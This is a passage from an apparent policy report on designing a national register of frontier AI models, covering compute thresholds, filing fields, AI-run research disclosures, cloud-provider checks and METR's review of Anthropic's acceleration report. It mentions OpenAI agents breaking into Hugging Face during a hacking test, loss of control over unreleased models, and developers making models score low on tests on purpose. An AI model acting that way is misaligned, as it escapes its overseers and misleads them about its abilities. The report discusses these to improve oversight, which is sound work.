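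A company that modified Larkfield's model could therefore use almost 10^26 operations without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with a tenth of that would normally count as a systemic risk. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a thirtieth of the limit for Larkfield's model. Two companies could thus make identical changes but have different duties because only one of the original developers published its compute. A drafter could avoid this by using the fixed threshold in both cases.

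*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that few modifications currently use close to a third of the original model's training compute. The one-third test sensibly spares thousands of small companies from filing. But a little fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards, so officials should treat the test as a guide, as the guidelines allow, and look at what the modification did.

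The test does not apply to original developers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, says that a developer's later changes to its own model never create a new model. Outsiders may not know whether two products share a base model. In August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, considered whether OpenAI owed separate training-data summaries for two models, Luna and Sol, if it had built one on the other. AIAL decided to treat such models as separate in its future assessments.

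### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but each relationship is only approximate. They defend compute because officials can check it with little effort and developers cannot easily game it. A developer that cuts compute to avoid filing will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas if filing depended on test scores, it could make the model score low on purpose.

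One useful rule is that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duty that should depend on it. EU law on online platforms already works this way. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, but what it must then do about them does not depend on the number of users.

Some critics think training compute is too crude a measure even for deciding who must file. In a 2024 paper discussed by Heim and Koessler, Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that they may lock in particular technologies and business models. Recent models partly support the critics. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller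 models such as GPT-5. Other companies had moved compute from giant training runs to experiments, which help them find better methods but may never count towards any one model's training compute.

A compute threshold also needs some test of generality. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. The rules for general-purpose models do not cover it, even though it exceeds the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as an initial indication that a model is general-purpose.

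Under a filing duty, missing entries are a bigger problem than unnecessary forms, which do little harm, and Larkfield's distilled model shows how easily a model can go unreported. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that the thresholds remain in use mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, and no other measure of a model yet does that as cheaply.

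### Capability, clusters and sensitive uses

**Measured capability** is closer to what officials care about. One of the studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also for the Commission's research center, proposes combining scores from varied benchmarks into a single measure and comparing each model with the most advanced ones. This could catch a small model like o1-mini. But the scores are available only after training, and if an alarming result means a developer has to file, the developer has a reason not to test for one. Capability works better as a second test for models that officials have already selected by compute or have reason to suspect.

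A cluster trigger can miss a frontier developer. Larkfield's 87,000 chips can perform 8.7 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the 10^20 in Biden's order, yet they are training a model with three times the order's threshold for training compute. Larkfield also owns none of the chips. A cluster register is still useful because it lists where someone could train a frontier model, and officials can compare it with developers' filings.

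A trigger based on sensitive uses puts the burden on many more companies. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or health care. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Such a law could still miss a frontier model that its developer uses only for internal research.

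Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on data from biology, a sensitive field. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the lower threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many more organizations can build them, and data quality may matter more than compute.

The filing requirement could also depend on how many users a model has. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that recommends this criterion, while acknowledging that it could bring more companies under the rules. Counting users would help officials find models whose failure could disrupt many people's work, but only after those models are released.

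### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would start with how much a company spends. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

Part of their case is that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, should the lost work count? Does the total ever become final for a model that keeps learning after release? If a developer uses a large model to find a better design, then uses that design to train a much smaller model, should any of the large model's compute count toward the small one's total? An agency could answer these questions, but American states might answer them differently, and companies would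 have a reason to exploit whatever answers they got.

They also argue that many risks do not belong to any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as a team. They consider banks a better precedent than drug companies, because a bank's failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a pill does not usually change after it leaves the factory. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and also before any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, so nobody would need to decide whether an update was a new model.

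This last point is persuasive. Once a company is on the register, it can report on its important small models as well as its large ones, which solves much of the distillation problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They say that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

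A third difficulty is that a company like Larkfield can reach the frontier without being especially large. Its $800 million of research spending is below their threshold, and its $300 million of revenue is below New York's. A trigger based on money also needs its own definitions, because accountants would have to decide how much of a shared data center's cost was research and which engineers worked on "advanced" AI. That is probably easier than defining training compute, since companies already keep accounts, but officials could not check the result with a single multiplication.

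Spending thresholds can also go out of date, but only when companies far from the frontier start to cross them. If a leading developer's spending grows to many times the threshold, the developer still belongs on the register. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect spending thresholds to need changing much less often than thresholds based on models, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do.

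A drafter can combine the two approaches by requiring a developer to register if it plans a training run above a compute threshold or spends more than a set amount. Larkfield would have to register under the first test, and a rich company that had moved its compute into experiments would have to register under the second. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations and think that a partly model-based trigger could be a sensible intermediate step. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 also has a spending trigger.

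### How many filings each threshold would produce

Nobody has a complete count of frontier models, partly because companies keep some of them secret. Epoch AI's list, the best public one, runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus another 22 that might have been. Epoch estimates that only two of the 33 used more than 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

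Two forecasts suggest how quickly the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and gives yearly growth rates that imply about 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80.

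| Threshold | Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 33 | About 77 | 165 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | About 30 | 81 |

The figures for 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI forecasts faster growth, to more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

These are running totals, but an official's workload depends more on the number of new models. The first forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, and Epoch AI's implies about 20 above 10^26. If a specialist took two weeks to study each filing, the lower threshold would require one or two full-time specialists, and the higher one less than one. Either workload is feasible for a register. But both counts treat all the versions built on one training run as a single model, and a law that required a filing for each version could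 easily triple the work. *AI Model Registries* proposes letting developers group their models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable.

A register of companies would be shorter still, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This makes sense for the EU, where crossing the threshold requires a developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A country that required only a short notice could keep the lower threshold with little burden and save the higher one for any heavier duties.

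### Revising a threshold

A legislature can set a numerical threshold in the statute and let an agency change it. Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds as technology develops, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to block it.

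Officials who have the power to update the threshold may not use it. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold and that experts and governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. A statute could force a decision by requiring the agency to publish, on a fixed date, its reasons for changing the number or leaving it alone. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. A general review of the law every five years would be much too slow, because the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 3,000-fold in that time at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

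It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. But as chips get cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so Larkfield's $210 million run might cost about $105 million two years later. Another reason to raise the threshold is that society may learn to defend itself against a capability that once seemed alarming.

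Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI puts the largest, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the register focused on the leading developers, but a developer planning a run could not be sure whether it would have to file, because a rival might raise the threshold by announcing a larger run first. It would also drop models as dangerous as last year's leading models just as more companies became able to build them. An agency that sets the threshold itself can weigh these effects. It could raise the threshold at once, since that only relieves companies of a duty, but should give a few months' notice before lowering it.

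If a threshold is too low, officials will be able to tell fairly soon from the filings. Universities and small companies will be filing, most entries will describe models that testers find unremarkable, and officials will stop reading them. A threshold that is too high is harder to detect because the models it misses are not in the register. Warning signs include an unregistered model that causes a serious incident or matches registered ones on tests, or a complete absence of filings. Cloud providers' records may also show a cluster of training runs just below the threshold, such as runs of 9.5 × 10^25 operations when the threshold is 10^26. This would suggest that developers were planning around the threshold, and that the number or the rules for counting operations should change.

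## What the register should record and when entries are updated

The 2024 proposal *AI Model Registries* probably has the most detailed list of fields for a registration form. It aims to keep the form short and to collect mostly information developers already have. But it predates the 2026 concerns about internal use and AI-run research, so it needs more fields to cover them, and a few of its existing fields could be dropped.

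### What each field is for

An entry begins with the developer's legal and trading names, company number, legal form, address and emergency contact, followed by each model's name, release date and current status. Officials need these details to find the company responsible for a model, and they can confirm most of them in the ordinary company register. The emergency number should stay confidential because a fraudster could call it posing as an official, and the only good way to check it is to call it now and then.

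The developer also states whether outsiders can obtain the model's parameters, training data or source code. If the parameters are public, officials know that suspending the model will not stop people who already have a copy from using it. The developer discloses no secret by answering, and anyone can check the answer by trying to download the files.

Officials use a model's size, training compute and number of training tokens to make forecasts and to confirm that the model belongs on the register. Rivals also want these numbers, because training a model efficiently depends partly on the proportions between them. *AI Model Registries* allows an error of 10% for parameters and compute and 5% for data. It asks for active parameters as well as the total, which avoids the tenfold ambiguity described earlier.

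The reported figures can be partly checked against one another, since pre-training compute should be about six times the active parameters multiplied by the tokens. Honest errors within the three margins could still make the reported compute differ from that estimate by almost 30%. The proposed compute figure also includes fine-tuning and other later training. If Larkfield's later training took 7.5 × 10^25 operations, its correct total of 3.75 × 10^26 would be 25% above the estimate even without any errors. Recording compute for pre-training and later training separately would remove this discrepancy.

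The developer describes its training data by ticking categories such as text, voice recordings, genetic data and chemical toxicity. A biosecurity agency that sees a tick beside genetic data might ask for the model's test results. The form leaves out the data's sources and copyright status, because companies treat their sources as trade secrets and fear lawsuits over them. Officials could verify the ticks only by inspecting the data or the company's records of it.

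A model's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged and connected, is harder to justify as a field. To make sense of a model's size, officials need to know whether it is dense. But *AI Model Registries* also proposes recording the number and types of layers and any significant departure from standard designs. An original design may be a company's most valuable secret, and officials would struggle to verify the description, so companies would have a reason to keep it vague. It is also hard to think of a decision that depends on the number of layers. A drafter could ask only whether the model is dense, what kinds of input it takes and whether it can look things up in outside sources.

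The proposal is more cautious about hardware. It recommends recording the total speed of the developer's clusters, the name of any cloud provider and, less firmly, the number and type of chips. It leaves out the chips' locations because spies and saboteurs could use them, and governments do lose sensitive records. A 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, for example, affected 22.1 million records. Officials who enforce export controls do need the locations, but an agency used to handling secrets could hold them separately. The cloud provider's name is probably the most useful hardware field, because officials can use it to check the filing against the provider's records.

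A description of the company's security measures helps officials judge how easily someone could steal the model, but a detailed description would also help a thief. The research institute RAND has published a scale of security levels for protecting model parameters, which *AI Model Registries* mentions as a possible standard. A company could file its level on that scale and keep the detailed plan on its premises, where a specialist inspector could check it against the locks and access logs.

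Test results are the best evidence of danger on the form, but leaking them could be especially harmful because they may reveal which safeguards fail and how. The developer would report its methods, its scores, any successful attempts to break the safeguards and, where possible, the result on each question, so that officials could see whether a middling score hides a few alarming answers. Officials can repeat a test if they have access to the model and the necessary skill. Like Biden's order, the proposal does not require any particular test. The form could at least list the main dangers and require the developer to write "not tested" beside any it skipped.

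Developers can describe in a few sentences what a model does, and officials can check the description by using the model. Most general-purpose models would have nearly the same description, though, so this field is useful mainly when the developer has found an unexpected use in testing. An account of monitoring after release covers what the company watches for, what triggers a response and when it would contact the government. In an emergency, a duty officer could use the account to work out what the company is probably already doing, but criminals could also learn from it what the company does not watch for. Officials can check the account properly only after an incident, by comparing it with what the company did.

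New York's disclosure statement covers only the developer. The EU AI Act's technical documentation requirements for models with systemic risk are stricter than the 2024 proposal's on several subjects.

| Subject | New York's statement | *AI Model Registries* | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts | Names, company number, address, emergency contact | Not a listed subject |
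| Size and design | Nothing | Parameters and a high-level description | Parameters, architecture, main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Compute and hardware | Nothing | Operations, cluster speed, cloud provider | Operations, training time, energy use |
| Training data | Nothing | Amount and broad types | Type, origin, selection and cleaning methods, checks for bias |
| Tests | Nothing | Results of any tests the developer ran | Test methods and results, including adversarial testing |
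| Security and monitoring | Nothing | A description of each | Covered by separate duties |

European developers keep this documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office only when asked, so it can be long without anyone having to read it all. A national register could likewise have developers file only what officials need quickly, such as contacts, compute and test results, and keep a record of the rest to provide on request.

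### Internal use and research done by AI

The 2024 list has no field for models that a company uses only internally. Narayan notes that leading companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organizations complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted binding standards and independent audits, which a new field would not provide.

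A field on the internal use of unreleased models could still be useful. For each such model above the threshold, the developer would state what work the model does, when that work began, whether the model can reach the internet or change code without a person's approval, and which safeguards are off. A company that cannot answer these questions has a problem that officials should know about. The answers should be confidential because they would reveal products in development. Inspectors could check them against access logs.

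AI companies also use their models to do AI research. If AI takes over most of that work, progress could become too fast for any schedule of reviewing thresholds and safety standards. In October 2026, the same advocacy group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

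The group had published a detailed scheme two months earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover Larkfield because of its $210 million run. Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how far AI had automated its research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. No developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure.

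The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced. The share of computing power is harder to interpret than to audit, because agents that waste computing power on failed experiments would raise it while contributing little.

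Each report would also cover human oversight. Developers would have to show, for example, that people can and do step in before AI-written work enters wider research, and that the work does not arrive too fast for them to assess it. They would also report the proportion of AI output that a person examines. Suppose Larkfield's agents write 20,000 code changes a week, and its ten engineers can each review 40 a day. In a five-day week, the engineers review 2,000 changes, or 10%. If the agents' output triples, that proportion falls to about 3%, even though nobody decided to reduce oversight. An official who saw the drop could ask Larkfield how it planned to respond.

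Tests of a model's abilities would not reveal a change like this. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests may not reflect how much companies automate, and they propose metrics for automation and its effects on progress and oversight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks the government in its *AI action plan comment* to measure automation inside the leading developers. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for companies to publish information about these trends. Under the August scheme, the public would get only summaries of what companies report about safety, testing and oversight, and an annual report combining the companies' figures.

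### When the developer should file

*AI Model Registries* would require developers to register a model only before its public release. By then a developer knows the final compute and test results, and it need not register the many experimental models it never releases. The paper concedes that a model can cause harm earlier, through theft or loss of control during testing. It notes that US drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacture. In the long term, it recommends oversight during development, once governments can handle it.

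Suppose Larkfield books its chips in January 2027, starts its 100-day pre-training run on March 1 and releases the model on September 20. At a steady pace, the run would pass 10^26 operations a third of the way through, on about April 3.

| When Larkfield files | Date | Days before release | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it plans the run | January 29 | 234 | Expected compute, dates, cloud provider |
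| At the start | March 1 | 203 | The same, with a firm date |
| On crossing 10^26 operations | April 3 | 170 | Measured compute and early results |
| Just before release | September 20 | 0 | Final compute, test results and safeguards |

Filing at the planning stage gives officials the most time, but companies change their plans and may disagree about when an idea becomes a plan. A statute could require filing when a company makes a commitment that leaves a record, such as reserving the chips. The start of a run is easier to date, and filing then would give officials only a month less in this example. Waiting until the model crosses the threshold is a weaker option, because Larkfield knows from the outset that it will cross. Filing at that point is useful mainly when a run grows beyond its original plan.

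The main weakness of a register tied to release is that it omits unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, so officials would not have learned from such a register that the model existed or what OpenAI was testing.

Notice of the training run might have revealed the model's existence, if the run was large enough, but not the hacking test that took place later. An entry on internal use could have covered the test. It would not have kept the agents off the internet, but it might have saved time afterwards, because officials who heard of a strange intrusion could have checked which companies were running hacking tests and called the people in charge. They might have thought to call a company as prominent as OpenAI anyway, so the entry would help more with a little-known developer.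 Requiring a separate notice for every risky test would give officials too much to read, but one standing entry for each testing program, naming the person in charge, seems reasonable.

A good compromise is to have the developer file in stages, reporting only what it knows at each one. It would send a short notice before the training run, add an entry when it begins using the model internally, and complete the record by the day of release.

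### Keeping entries current

New York requires renewal every two years, which is often enough for names and addresses but too slow for facts about models. The compute behind leading models would grow about 25-fold between renewals at the rate Epoch AI estimates. *AI Model Registries* proposes that developers review their entries twice a year and either correct them or confirm that they are still accurate. It argues that yearly updates would leave entries stale, and that the quarterly reports BIS proposed would put constant pressure on companies without producing much more information about safety. This reasoning was fair for fields such as size and architecture, but it is less convincing for AI-run research, which may change a great deal in three months.

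A duty to report material changes can make information available sooner, but someone has to decide which changes are material. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish new documentation when they release a new model or give an existing one a "substantial and new capability". Each company would presumably be the first to judge what counts as substantial, and it might decide that an awkward discovery does not.

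Event-based notices leave less to judgment, because the rule names the events. Obvious candidates are publication or theft of a model's parameters, the first internal use of a new model and a change of emergency contact. The four-day notice in the August scheme follows the American rule that public companies must promptly tell investors about major events. The trigger for the four-day notice, a "material shift" in automation, is still vague. The agency could define it, for example, as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research computing that runs without human approval. Other changes could wait for the twice-yearly confirmation.

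The register should also keep old entries when developers replace them. Anthropic has proposed that companies keep old versions of their safety frameworks for at least five years, which seems a sensible minimum here too.

### When an updated model becomes a new one

Developers often release improved versions of their models. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a group of eight models when the company described it in 2020, and by 2024 at least fifty models had that name. Requiring a full entry for each version would create unnecessary work, but a single entry for the whole group would soon be wrong if it were never updated.

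*AI Model Registries* borrows an approach from drug regulation, where one entry can cover several strengths of the same medicine. A developer would group similar models into a family and keep full details only for the most capable version on each measure. It would report only the name of a new version, unless that version exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous-capability test. After two years, the developer must start a new family.

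The drafter has to specify what the 20% is measured against. Suppose Larkfield's full entry lists 3.75 × 10^26 operations and each update adds 10% to the total. No update reaches 20% if the baseline is the previous version, although after eight of them the model has taken more than twice the original compute. If the baseline is the last full entry, the second update brings the total to 21% above it and Larkfield has to file again. The rule also works badly for test scores. Under the proposal, a developer would file a new entry when a score rises by 20% or passes a fixed mark such as 80%. A model that already scores 85% has passed the mark and cannot improve by 20%, so officials would need a harder test.

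Developers might also put every model in one family to avoid paperwork. To discourage this, the proposal would hold every model in a family to the requirements for the most capable one. All models in a family would also have to share the same security requirements and degree of openness. If Larkfield published the parameters of its small distilled model but kept the large one private, it would have to put them in separate families.

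Some improvements barely change a model's size or training compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of the model, the computing power behind it and its scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, the group therefore prefers to target developers instead of individual models. Officials would still want to know when a company gives an old model new tools that make it much better at hacking, which is a good reason to require notice of major gains in dangerous abilities.

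### A year of filings for Larkfield

For example, a national register that follows the staged approach could require developers to give notice 30 days before any run above 10^26 operations, file an entry before they first use a model internally, and complete it by the day of release. Developers would report on AI-run research every quarter and report material changes in it within four business days. They would confirm their other entries in January and July.

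| Date in 2027 | What happens at Larkfield | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | A quarter has ended | Research report and confirmation of existing entries |
| January 29 | It has booked chips for the run | Notice with expected compute, dates and cloud provider |
| March 1 | Pre-training starts | Nothing, unless the plan has changed |
| April 15 | A quarter has ended | Research report |
| June 14 | Engineers begin using the model in their research | Internal-use entry with access, safeguards and early test results |
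| July 15 | A quarter has ended | Research report and confirmation of existing entries |
| August 10 | It finds that the AI-run share of its research computing has jumped from 15% to 40% | Notice of a material change, due August 16 |
| September 20 | The model goes on sale | Full entry |
| October 15 | A quarter has ended | Research report |
| November 8 | It releases an update with 10% more compute | Name of the new version |
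| December 13 | It releases another update with 10% more again | New full entry |

Larkfield makes ten filings in the year, six of them before the model goes on sale. If the two full entries took 100 hours each and the others took 20, the work would take 360 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $72,000, or about 0.03% of the cost of the run. A missed deadline is the greater risk, so the office should send reminders and let a company correct an honest mistake without penalty.

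These filings would come on top of a notice to the European Commission if Larkfield planned to sell the model in the EU.

### Who may see the entries

The public needs to know which developers and released models are registered, but little else from the register. *AI Model Registries* proposes a website where customers can check whether a model is registered, while only approved officials can see the rest. Unreleased models should not appear on the website, since even a name could reveal a secret project to rivals. The paper also proposes a logo for developers to show that they have registered, but customers could easily mistake it for a safety certificate, and they can already check registration on the website.

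Some information should be public even if companies would prefer to keep it private. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), would have the US Federal Trade Commission set one list of information that developers must give the commission and another that they must publish. The information includes how developers train a model, a summary of the training data and whether they collect data from users. Separate lists make it easier for developers to give officials sensitive details without hiding everything else from customers.

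Combined statistics can inform the public too, but they can reveal a company's secrets when few companies file. If only two developers report their spending on hacking tests, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to find the other's. When a figure comes from so few companies, the office should publish a broad range or nothing.

Government staff should see only the fields they need. The duty officer needs the contacts, a biosecurity agency needs the biological test results, and neither needs the architecture. The statute should exempt confidential entries from freedom-of-information requests, as the August scheme would for trade secrets, and require a log of who opens each file.

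Officials elsewhere may need the same facts. New York could share its reports without new legislation, through the financial regulators' platform that Narayan suggests. If a company reported a dangerous internal model to New York, officials in California could learn of it without waiting for a separate report. A shared platform should also be cheaper and safer than separate state platforms or emailed files.

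States would face practical obstacles to sharing incident reports. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator and might need special access. New York's exemption from disclosure may not bind another state, so each state should confirm that its own public-records law protects the reports before it receives any. A breach in one state could also expose reports from every state. States could limit the damage by sharing a short alert that names the company and the type of danger, and releasing the full report only to officials who ask for it and give a reason.

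## Checking filings and enforcing the duty

A filing duty can fail because a developer never files or files something false or misleading. A missing filing is harder to detect, because a company with no entry may have trained nothing or may have trained a large model without reporting it. When a company does file, officials can check whether its figures are consistent with one another and with the company's own logs.

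*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) says it is unclear how anyone could verify the entries in a model registry. That still seems true of entries on test results and safeguards. The size of a training run is easier to check, because a large run leaves traces in the records of companies that sell chips, computing time and electricity.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

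Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. A cloud provider would verify the identity and owners of any customer approaching a compute threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. It could estimate a customer's compute use without looking at the customer's data, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations.

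Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up, rents 87,000 chips for 100 days, or about 209 million chip-hours. At full rated speed, that would be 7.5 × 10^26 operations. The provider doesn't know that Larkfield gets only 40% of the rated speed, so it can work out the run's maximum size from the bill, but not its actual size. The maximum is enough for a search, because nobody can reach 10^26 operations on chips like these with fewer than about 28 million chip-hours. Officials could ask every provider which customers used more than that and check which of them have no entry.

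Some of those customers will have done nothing wrong, since serving a popular model to users also takes many chips. Egan and Heim note that providers often cannot tell training from use, and some sell "confidential" services designed to prevent them from seeing what a customer is running. The type of cluster and the way its chips are connected can help distinguish the two. Even when a company is training a model, its total computing during development may be two to four times what the final run takes. A match in the records therefore justifies questioning the customer but seldom proves a violation.

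A developer could also split its purchases. After the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their deposits to stay below the limit, and Congress made the practice a crime. If Larkfield spread its run evenly across ten providers, each would see about 21 million chip-hours, under the search line. That would be awkward, since training works best on one closely connected cluster. Renting from a single provider through several shell companies would be easier. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists, using cryptography that reveals only the names they have in common, although antitrust law might first need clarifying. They also hoped that a new federal rule on reporting companies' real owners would expose shell companies, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

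Cloud records don't cover developers that own their chips, including some of the largest. For these developers, officials can use chip sellers' delivery records and electricity use. If each of Larkfield's chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster would draw about 120 megawatts, as much as a small city. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which held AI chips. A government could probably check the ones on its own territory. Electricity use can identify a site where someone could be training a frontier model, but officials still have to find out who is using the site and for what.

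Employees know things these records leave out, such as whether a run took place, whether the company skipped a test, and what an unreleased model is doing inside the company. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards for tips about violations, as the United States does for money laundering. A filing statute should at least protect employees who report violations and override any contract that forbids reporting. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so officials would still need documents before acting on one.

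| Check | Can it reveal an undeclared run? | What it can test in a declared one |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer records | Yes, on rented chips | Whether the compute figure is plausible |
| Chip sales and power data | They can reveal the site, but not what it is doing | Whether the declared hardware exists |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Anything the staff know about |
| Audits | Rarely, since the company chooses or knows the subject | Compute, test results, research figures |
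| Inspections | Only if officials know where to go | Security, access logs, internal use |

### Testing a declared run

Suppose Larkfield files an entry that puts its run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. An auditor would start with the cloud bill, which lists 209 million chip-hours. If the run were as small as Larkfield claimed, the chips would have averaged only 12% of their rated speed. Larkfield might reply that most of the time went on experiments. The auditor would then ask for the scheduling logs, which record the jobs that ran on each group of chips, and add up the ones that produced the final model. Larkfield could forge logs that agreed with the bill, the number of parameters and the amount of data, but this would take several people, and any of them could expose the company.

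Test results are much harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it reported and copied the scores correctly, but judging whether the tests were hard enough takes specialists, whom most governments lack. Singer and colleagues find in *Trust but Verify* that even California, whose approach depends on checking companies' claims, still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

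Inspections are useful for checking facts that someone has to see in person, such as who can enter a server room or switch off a safeguard. US law limits such inspections, however. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not ask a neutral official to review the demand before they complied. A statute could address that concern by letting a company quickly challenge an inspection before a judge, while forbidding it to alter records in the meantime.

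### METR's check on Anthropic

The best recent example of an outsider checking a developer's account was not legally required. Anthropic's safety policy treats it as an early warning if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI sped up the research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the subject and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought too coarse.

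In its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

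METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

Nothing in the public version was clearly false, since 1.97 is less than two, so a penalty for false statements would be of little use in a case like this. METR's team mostly concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If a form asks only whether a company has passed a threshold of two, a company at 1.97 can truthfully answer no. A drafter can get a more informative answer by asking for the central estimate, the range and the method.

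METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, it saw training metrics and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Brinsa notes, however, that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the models. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers.

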